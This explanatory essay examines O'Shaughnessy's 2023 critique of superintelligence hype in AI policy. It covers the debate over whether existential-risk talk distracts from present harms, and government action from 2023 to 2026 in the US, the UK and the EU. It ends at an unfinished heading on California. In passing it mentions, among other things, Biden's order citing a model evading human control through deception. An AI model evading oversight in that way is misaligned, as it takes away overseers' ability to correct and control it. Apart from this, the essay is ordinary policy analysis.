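# Matt O'Shaughnessy's 2023 Carnegie critique of superintelligence hype in AI policy

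## What the commentary argued in September 2023

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* is a commentary by Matt O'Shaughnessy, a machine learning specialist who was then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Carnegie, which takes no institutional position on policy questions, published it on 14 September 2023. O'Shaughnessy warned governments against building AI policy around superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that surpasses human abilities in virtually all domains. He thought this could draw effort away from known problems, justify expensive measures and shut people out of the debate. He saw early signs of such a shift but did not claim to have shown that policy had already gone wrong.

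### The turn to extinction risk in 2023

The commentary appeared less than ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

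A shorter statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Extinction is the clearest case of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

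Neither group asked governments to neglect the harms that AI already causes or plainly threatens, such as bias, privacy loss, disinformation and lost work. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and asked for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing. O'Shaughnessy worried about how the fear of superintelligence would affect priorities once it reached people in government.

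By the summer of 2023, talk of superintelligence had reached political leaders. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the chief executives of three leading AI companies on 24 May, and O'Shaughnessy reports that he afterwards referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI. That word does not appear in the UK Government's official account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak did use the term that October, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, where he placed loss of control over a "super intelligence" among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". In June President Joe Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met eight AI scientists, and that some were very worried that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning" (Washington Examiner, 2023). O'Shaughnessy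 adds that superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at a meeting of the UN Security Council. He also pointed out that Britain was planning a global summit on AI "safety", a word that people often associate with superintelligence, when the organisers might have chosen privacy, labour or human rights as the theme.

### Doubts about the path to superintelligence

O'Shaughnessy grants that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, so policymakers have to reason from assumptions, as they do when judging whether China will invade Taiwan. That comparison also helps his opponents, since governments prepare for an invasion without proof that it will come. But he argues that leaders are far less able to judge claims about a new technology, especially when the media and investors reward hype. He thinks leaders have overlooked several weaknesses in the case for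 superintelligence.

Urgency about AI in 2023 came largely from a trend in which developers built steadily better systems by using more data and computing power. O'Shaughnessy expected further small improvements but saw no guarantee that the trend would last, because many past trends in machine learning had ended. As evidence, he cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training of the company's next model might not begin for "some time", and inferred that new technical breakthroughs must come first. The remark is weak evidence for this, because a company can delay training for many reasons. Altman mentioned no technical obstacle when he told a Senate hearing in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months.

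Even a trend that could continue in principle might become too expensive. Developers might use up the high-quality text available online. They had secured computing power through deals with the largest cloud companies, and some had changed their business models so they could spend hundreds of millions of dollars more on training. O'Shaughnessy doubted that they could sustain this spending if investors lost enthusiasm.

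He also questioned the method used by AI systems in 2023, which was to reproduce statistical relationships in their training data. These systems still made up basic facts, gave unreliable answers to simple prompts and handled unfamiliar events poorly. More work on the same method would probably make them somewhat more reliable. But he wrote that many computer scientists believe provably reliable systems will need fundamental breakthroughs that might never come.

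Finally, O'Shaughnessy questions whether AI's abilities will generalize. He argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" encourages people to see human qualities in algorithms, and so to treat brilliance at some tasks as a step towards human-like intelligence. As a counterexample, he notes that generative AI had stunned experts with its creative work, while massive investment in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. He expected emotional intelligence and leadership to be even harder for AI.

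O'Shaughnessy's points about data and money concern whether developers can keep scaling up, and his points about reliability and generality concern whether scaling would lead to superintelligence even if they could. Together, these points give reason to distrust confident claims that superintelligence is close. They do not show that it is impossible or even remote, and O'Shaughnessy gives no probability or date. They are also judgements about the AI of 2023, and later progress would test them.

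### AI as one more step in a long change

O'Shaughnessy's alternative to the superintelligence narrative is that AI continues the decades-long growth in the role of maths and data in modern life. He calls the resulting problems evolutionary because they continue old disputes. Questions about which values a language model should reflect resemble the unresolved argument over how social media algorithms select content. Police who use AI to forecast where crime will happen face the known flaws of earlier predictive policing. Both cases raise questions of privacy, fairness and civil rights that people have debated for decades.

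O'Shaughnessy still thinks AI can cause harm. It had already made disinformation easier to produce, and systems far short of superintelligence could widen inequality. He also accepts that complex and opaque algorithms make errors and bias harder to find and correct.

An obvious objection to using search engines and word processors as precedents is that AI systems, unlike them, increasingly act on their own. O'Shaughnessy replies that people usually play the central role in the most striking examples, when those are examined closely. He credits the celebrated "AI discoveries" in science to the researchers who recast old problems into a form that AI could handle. The older technologies are good precedents as long as people keep directing the work, but much weaker ones if AI systems begin to choose and pursue the steps themselves. The examples available in 2023 could not show which would happen.

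### Whether the concern diverts resources

O'Shaughnessy then gives leaders three questions to ask. He begins with what is now called the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. He says governments could in theory deal with both, but in practice have to choose because their time, money and political capital are limited. He supports this with two examples from earlier in 2023, whose original texts are public.

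Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. All were non-binding, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). O'Shaughnessy writes that the commitments apply only to hypothetical models beyond the current frontier and largely let companies "off the hook" for the reliability and economic risks of systems they were already bringing to market.

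The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is less sweeping. Where "commitments mention particular models", it restricts those commitments to generative models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope".

| Commitment | Refers to models or systems in scope | Covers bias or privacy |
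|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial testing before release | Yes | Bias |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | No | No |
| 3. Protecting unreleased models from theft | Yes | No |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Yes | No |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | Yes | No |
| 6. Public reports on abilities and limits | Yes | Bias |
| 7. Research on risks to society | No | Bias and privacy |
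| 8. Using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | No | No |

So "only" is wrong as a description of the whole document, which includes both bias and privacy. O'Shaughnessy's point about its effect is better supported. The most definite promises, to test models and report on them, did not cover the products people were using that summer. The seventh commitment has no such limit, but it commits companies to prioritising research and supporting their safety teams, which is hard to check. On economic risk, the document offers little beyond support for training students and workers.

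The document is weak evidence, though, that superintelligence caused the gap. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. It would have covered a model slightly better than GPT-4, which companies were to test for bias and discrimination as well as for help with weapons and the ability to copy itself. Existing products were also subject to the law. Fortune (2023) reported that US agencies had promised that spring to act against AI products that broke civil rights and consumer protection rules.

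O'Shaughnessy's other example is Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He says that Altman avoided difficult questions about OpenAI's products by talking about speculative future systems, and that he "brushed off" questions on privacy and copyright. The exchanges, published on the site Tech Policy Press in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), support only part of this.

O'Shaughnessy correctly quotes Altman as saying that his licensing scheme, under which developers would need government permission before training or releasing certain models, was "not for what these models are capable of today". Altman was answering Senator Mazie Hirono, who had asked what sort of licensing could protect the country from harmful content. He first proposed requiring labels on generated images. When Hirono remarked that this needed no licensing scheme, he agreed and said that licences were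 for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. Senator Jon Ossoff later asked him where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said that the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer to go by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Neither requires superintelligence, and the first is close to the disinformation problem that O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to address.

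Altman gave fuller answers on privacy than "brushed off" suggests. He told Ossoff that a national privacy law would "be good", and that users should at least be able to keep their data out of training and delete it easily. When Ossoff asked how this would work for personal information that companies scrape from the open web, Altman replied that he had meant only the data that users type in, which left out a large part of the problem.

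The criticism applies best to copyright. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit to seeking artists' consent before training models on their songs, voices or likenesses. He said that creators "deserve control" over the use of their work and should benefit from the technology, but he did not make the commitment. When Senator Amy Klobuchar pressed him about paying local newspapers, he said that GPT-4 was a poor source of recent news.

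In these exchanges on privacy and copyright, Altman avoided firm answers by being vague or narrowing the question, not by turning to superintelligence. When Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs instead. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", and Altman called the emphasis on current risks appropriate but asked for time on future ones too. The hearing is good evidence that a chief executive can win praise without giving firm answers, but poor evidence that talk of superintelligence crowded out present harms.

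### Costs and exclusion

The second question for leaders was whether poorly understood fears were being used to justify policies with serious downsides. O'Shaughnessy's first example was the US-led effort to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors. He thought the Biden administration had so far balanced the benefits of slowing China's technological progress against the danger of inflaming the conflict between the two powers, but that a belief in imminent superintelligence could lead to more extreme restrictions.

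His other example is licensing before training, which he expected to slow innovation by burdening small businesses and open-source developers. Supporters of licensing had already acknowledged this problem at the Senate hearing, where Altman wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source projects the heaviest rules and Marcus warned that badly designed regulation could leave only the big players standing. O'Shaughnessy's broader argument is that a measure aimed solely at superintelligence is especially likely to impose heavy burdens and achieve little. This follows if the risk is remote, but someone who thinks the risk is substantial will expect the same measure to achieve more, so this argument depends on his earlier doubts about the technology.

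Finally, he argued that treating AI as an urgent security matter leaves some groups out of policymaking. Leaders take such matters to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, which concentrate on great power competition and the economic security of rich countries. Civil society groups, which have historically had the strongest expertise on AI and civil rights, have no seat there. Marginalised people and less powerful countries tend to be excluded first, which makes it harder for the United States to keep the world's AI rules from fragmenting. He also feared a loss of public trust at home, citing Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's warning that mishandling the disruption from AI could bring a "political backlash" like the one against globalisation.

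O'Shaughnessy gives no example of a decision that would have been different if other people had taken part. Sunak's meeting in May fits the pattern, since the official account lists only two ministers and three chief executives as present. But the risks they discussed included disinformation, so the narrow guest list did not keep present harms off the agenda altogether.

O'Shaughnessy accepts that leaders are right to consider the security issues AI raises. He also acknowledges that evidence may one day show superintelligence to be "more than just science fiction", and his advice applies only until then. He does not say what would count as such evidence, or how much time governments would have to act once they had it.

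## Replies from AI safety researchers and tests of the distraction claim, 2023 to 2025

No AI safety researcher appears to have answered O'Shaughnessy by name. But the distraction claim was already common when he wrote, and researchers had begun replying to others who made it. The most prominent was *Nature*, which ran an editorial in June 2023 headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors thought that talk of doom encouraged countries to race each other for AI, weakened calls for regulation and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. O'Shaughnessy also feared that a narrow circle could end up making AI policy, but the editors thought the damage was already under way.

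### Policies that serve both concerns

One reply was that governments need not choose between addressing present harms and existential risk, because the same policies would reduce both. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* lists three such policies, two of them from the AI Now Institute, a research group best known for criticising the power of technology companies.

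AI Now wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be liable for the harm it causes, even if they use a legal disclaimer to pass responsibility to their customers. The Center thought this would help victims of misinformation and biased algorithms and give companies a reason to think about safety from the start. AI Now also wanted regulators to examine AI throughout its development, not only once it is in use. Rules on training data could reduce bias and protect copyright holders, and the Center thought they could also stop AI systems from learning the wrong goals and slow the race for more capable models.

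The third policy, human oversight, came from the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal. A person with the power to override an AI system can correct a biased decision, and might also be able to shut down a dangerous system in time.

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, Brauner and Chan traced both kinds of harm to the same two causes. They had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and gather signatures for it. The first cause, they argued, is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. An American health system, for example, meant to allocate care by need, but its algorithm measured need by past spending and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The second cause is that companies and governments face pressure to deploy AI quickly and are seldom held to account. The Dutch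 tax authority, for instance, used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. They accepted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

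That difference matters more when a government has to write rules. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would help it find frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, but would probably miss a fraud-scoring system like the Dutch one. Liability has the opposite weakness, since no court could award damages after human extinction. It can reduce that risk only if the fear of paying for smaller harms makes companies more careful in general.

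Still, the overlap narrows the dispute with O'Shaughnessy. He objected most to measures that address "only speculative superintelligence concerns", and none of the Center's three proposals is limited to those concerns. Licensing before training is harder to defend on those grounds because its main purpose is to control future models.

### Price's case for a low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered *Nature*'s editorial with an argument about risk management. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) criticised the editorial in July, two months before O'Shaughnessy's commentary. The later version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

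Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. An AI that could kill eight billion people would have to carry a much lower risk than either figure.

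For a stricter standard, Price uses commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If about three a year end in a serious accident, the rate is about one in 12 million, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He suggests this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

The comparison with aviation shows why the limit on risk should be low, but not exactly how low. Aviation risk can be measured per flight, and there is a long record of accidents to draw on. For AI, it is unclear whether the limit should apply to each new model, each year or the whole development of the technology, and these would be very different limits.

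Price considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the harm is large enough, anyone could block any project by imagining a bad enough outcome. He calls this a reasonable point and says that in practice decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he denies that the objection applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI with human-level intelligence would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Such figures are guesses, but anyone who wants to dismiss the risk needs a good reason to put it hundreds of thousands of times lower.

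This conflicts directly with O'Shaughnessy's closing advice, under which future evidence would have to show that superintelligence is more than science fiction. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could do far more harm than wrongly preparing for it. But his principle does not determine how much a government should spend. O'Shaughnessy warned against "disproportionate effort", which allows for some effort, and Price agrees that limited time and money force choices.

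What counts as disproportionate depends on how likely the disaster is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the division into two opposed camps because people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe support many of the same policies. But they identify disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control as one root of the disputes over how to divide resources and whether one cause gains at the other's expense. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see any money spent on it as a diversion, even if no other AI programme loses funding.

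### What the distraction claim assumes

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction claim as a formal argument to test each step. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

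Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the increase better, since it made people both more eager to invest and more worried. They also attribute executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. In other industries, such as tobacco and energy, executives have usually played down the dangers of their products.

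Swoboda and colleagues offer thinner evidence on how companies steer discussion. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it publicly, but provides little evidence of what companies emphasise when they lobby. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction could follow if a company talked only about abstract future systems and played down current harms, but they consider this strategy risky because frightening politicians may bring more regulation.

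They cite President Biden's executive order and California's laws on deepfakes to show that politicians had not focused only on future risks. These examples are good evidence against the extreme claim that existential risk pushed everything else off the agenda, but they cannot show whether politicians would have done more about present harms if they had heard less about extinction.

Finally, Swoboda and colleagues argue that the four effects, even if real, need not cause distraction, because attention to one danger of AI can increase attention to others. They accept that there may be "some" distraction. Their example is that removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current AI but do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which is weaker than saying it is false.

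O'Shaughnessy's version of the claim requires only a limit on what governments can take on, not any of the four effects. That limit is real, but only evidence can show how attention to superintelligence affected work on other issues. The time might come from privacy and bias, or from something unrelated to AI. Interest in one risk might also persuade a legislature to hire AI specialists who then work on the others. Or it might raise the standing of people who care mainly about extinction, so that officials consult them on everything else too and give present harms less weight, even if nobody cuts a budget.

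### Search data and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily for evidence on an analysis Erich Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the existential risk side, complained that people on both sides had asserted their views without checking them. He looked at recent policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to organisations working on present harms, and the parallel with environmentalism, where climate change might have drawn attention away from air pollution.

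Grunewald used the search data in a rough statistical test to try to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in topics such as copyright, assuming that general interest in AI affects both. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Even the copyright result is hard to interpret, because most people who search for copyright are not thinking about AI.

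The grants show no sign of a collapse in funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so awards made that summer may reflect priorities set before the extinction debate took off.

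Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak and admitted that his causal model was inaccurate, since other factors probably affected the searches. He also counted the heavy emphasis on existential risk at Britain's AI summit as some evidence that it was crowding out other concerns. His data make a sudden loss of interest or funding in 2023 unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower effect. The grants also came from private foundations, not from the governments O'Shaughnessy was writing about.

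### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most careful test of the distraction claim, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

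Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

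The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim holds for public opinion, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate risks. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
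|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P value because testing many hypotheses makes some false positives likely. Only the rise in the first study is below 0.05.

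The exception in the table is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks, which narrowly missed the cut-off. The larger third study did not find this fall. But it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in each category, while the earlier studies asked about a single statement. The fall may have been chance, or it may depend on the country or the questions. The article's wording, that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, fits the results better than its title does.

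Participants in the third study also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing the immediate risks. This held even among those who had just read about existential threats.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that the experiments deal with individual opinion, and that distraction could also occur among groups that lobby governments. He did not think it had happened there either, because since Biden's executive order the two sides had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

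Narayanan's distinction matters for O'Shaughnessy's argument because a survey participant can give every risk a high score, while a senator who uses hearing time to ask about extinction has less time to ask about privacy. Public opinion is still relevant, since politicians who ignored present harms would be out of step with voters, but it cannot show how politicians divide their time or what they are willing to fight for.

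### Hearings and policy documents

Research on what policymakers said and wrote addresses O'Shaughnessy's concern more directly. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with Altman's. Leach concluded that senators and witnesses had sidelined present harms, but mainly by talking about AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability and the need for American leadership. Senator Blumenthal, for example, said he did not expect a pause in development and compared the industry to a gold rush.

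This partly supports O'Shaughnessy, who blamed hype about future AI in general as well as fear of it. One of Leach's examples is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that AI with broadly human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. But these examples were promises, whereas O'Shaughnessy's distraction claim was about fears. Leach also used theories of hidden power to look for recurring themes, and did not measure how much time each subject received. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were a substantial part of the programme.

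Superintelligence was almost absent from the reports of state AI committees in the US. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from 18 of these committees, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. None mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did. Unfair discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports and privacy in 44%. A passing reference was enough to count, so these figures do not measure how seriously the committees took each risk, but existential risk could not have been crowding out other topics in these reports.

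The committees nevertheless had the narrow membership that O'Shaughnessy feared. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report came from industry and only three from civic groups. Factors other than fear of superintelligence can therefore explain why civic groups have little say.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, reliability and failures of governance received more coverage than most social, economic and environmental risks. Security and reliability are also problems of existing AI, so this pattern does not necessarily show distraction. In a related MIT map of about 1,000 mostly American documents from the same archive, privacy and lack of transparency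 are among the five most covered risks. Environmental harm, the concentration of power and risks from interactions between AI systems are among the five least covered.

So some present harms did receive little attention, but the classification can't be used to determine why. Hung and colleagues combine documents from before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction became a public issue, and their archive typically leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on civil rights. They count documents and how much detail each contains, but not the money, staff or hours of debate that governments gave each AI risk. To test O'Shaughnessy's claim directly, a researcher would have to compare how governments divided those resources among the risks before and after that spring.

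## What governments did from October 2023 to the end of 2025

### Biden's executive order

Just over six weeks after O'Shaughnessy's commentary appeared, President Biden signed an order on AI that dealt with both present harms and future models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Biden told the Labor Department to write guidelines for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. He also ordered a report from the attorney general on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing, and guidance from the housing department on software that screens tenants. Officials also had to examine the personal data that federal agencies buy from brokers.

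Biden's order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold above every model publicly known at the time. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order's examples of serious danger were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and a model evading human control through deception. The AI safety side had long worried about the last of these, but the order does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

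The order devoted far more space to present harms, but its reporting rule had more force because it bound private companies. Most of the measures on work and civil rights called for reports, plans or guidance, and Biden could only "encourage" independent regulators to act. This was partly because discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, whereas no law made developers disclose a training run. Biden also wanted binding rules for the government's own use of AI. Agencies would have to check for discrimination in systems that affected people's rights and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human.

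President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. In the introduction, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason specific to AI. On 23 January, he made "global AI dominance" national policy and told officials to find and undo any work under Biden's order that hindered that goal, according to the Federal Register (2025).

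The reporting rule and the civil rights programme therefore ended at the same time. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for government use of AI with a version that kept testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses but dropped the specific duties on algorithmic discrimination.

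### Who took part at Bletchley and in the Senate

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. It warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, but also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights.

The first day had eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier models on society. The session on society dealt with elections, bias, crime and inequality. It was the only one of the four mainly about present harms, and it discussed them in relation to frontier models. The other four roundtables discussed what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

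The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better placed to deal with problems such as bias and disinformation. The Council of Europe, for instance, was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024. But the organisers had still decided which subject deserved a new summit and the attention of heads of government, and Grunewald counted this emphasis as some evidence of crowding out.

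In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity. The signatories, who included Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, complained that it favoured big technology companies and speculation about distant risks over the workers and communities AI already affected. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group concerned with AI's effects on society, did have places, but unions had little part in a meeting where technology companies were prominent. Bletchley is the best example of the exclusion O'Shaughnessy feared, although its only immediate results were a non-binding declaration and some voluntary agreements on testing.

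In Washington, Schumer and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with the heads of the main American union federation and a leading civil rights coalition. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. One of the nine was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", and another was about national security.

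The senators published their roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development, but largely left the details of regulation to Senate committees. AI Now, Accountable Tech and other groups responded with a "shadow report" accusing the senators of running a process that benefited companies seeking public money, and of offering little protection against discrimination or the abuse of workers. The roadmap also offered little to people worried about extinction, as it proposed no binding limits on frontier models. Congress never passed it as a package.

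### The EU's two sets of rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and built it around uses of AI that can harm people now. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of such systems must meet extra requirements. The Act also bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.

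The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of Biden's, and by outside estimates GPT-4 was already above it, so the EU's rules, unlike the voluntary commitments of July 2023, covered models that people were already using.

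Up to this point the Act is poor evidence of diversion, because lawmakers added rules for powerful models without removing the rules for hiring or credit. In November 2025, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. The Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, dates the omnibus's entry into force to 27 July 2026.

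| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

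As a result, developers of the largest models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, while the main protections for job applicants and borrowers will not apply until the end of 2027. O'Shaughnessy predicted this pattern, but lawmakers gave different reasons for it. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they blamed late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

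Late standards do not fully explain the difference. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and relied on a code of practice instead. A code is easier to arrange for a few large developers than for every company that makes hiring or credit software, so the Commission could have treated the two groups differently without being more concerned about catastrophe.

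The delay was also part of a much wider campaign to simplify EU rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts ten simplification packages since February 2025, including some on subjects far removed from superintelligence, such as farming and chemicals. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, noted the language about competitiveness that accompanied the changes. But she found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had mostly given itself more time. If she is right, the rules on present harms have been delayed but remain largely unchanged.

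### California tries both

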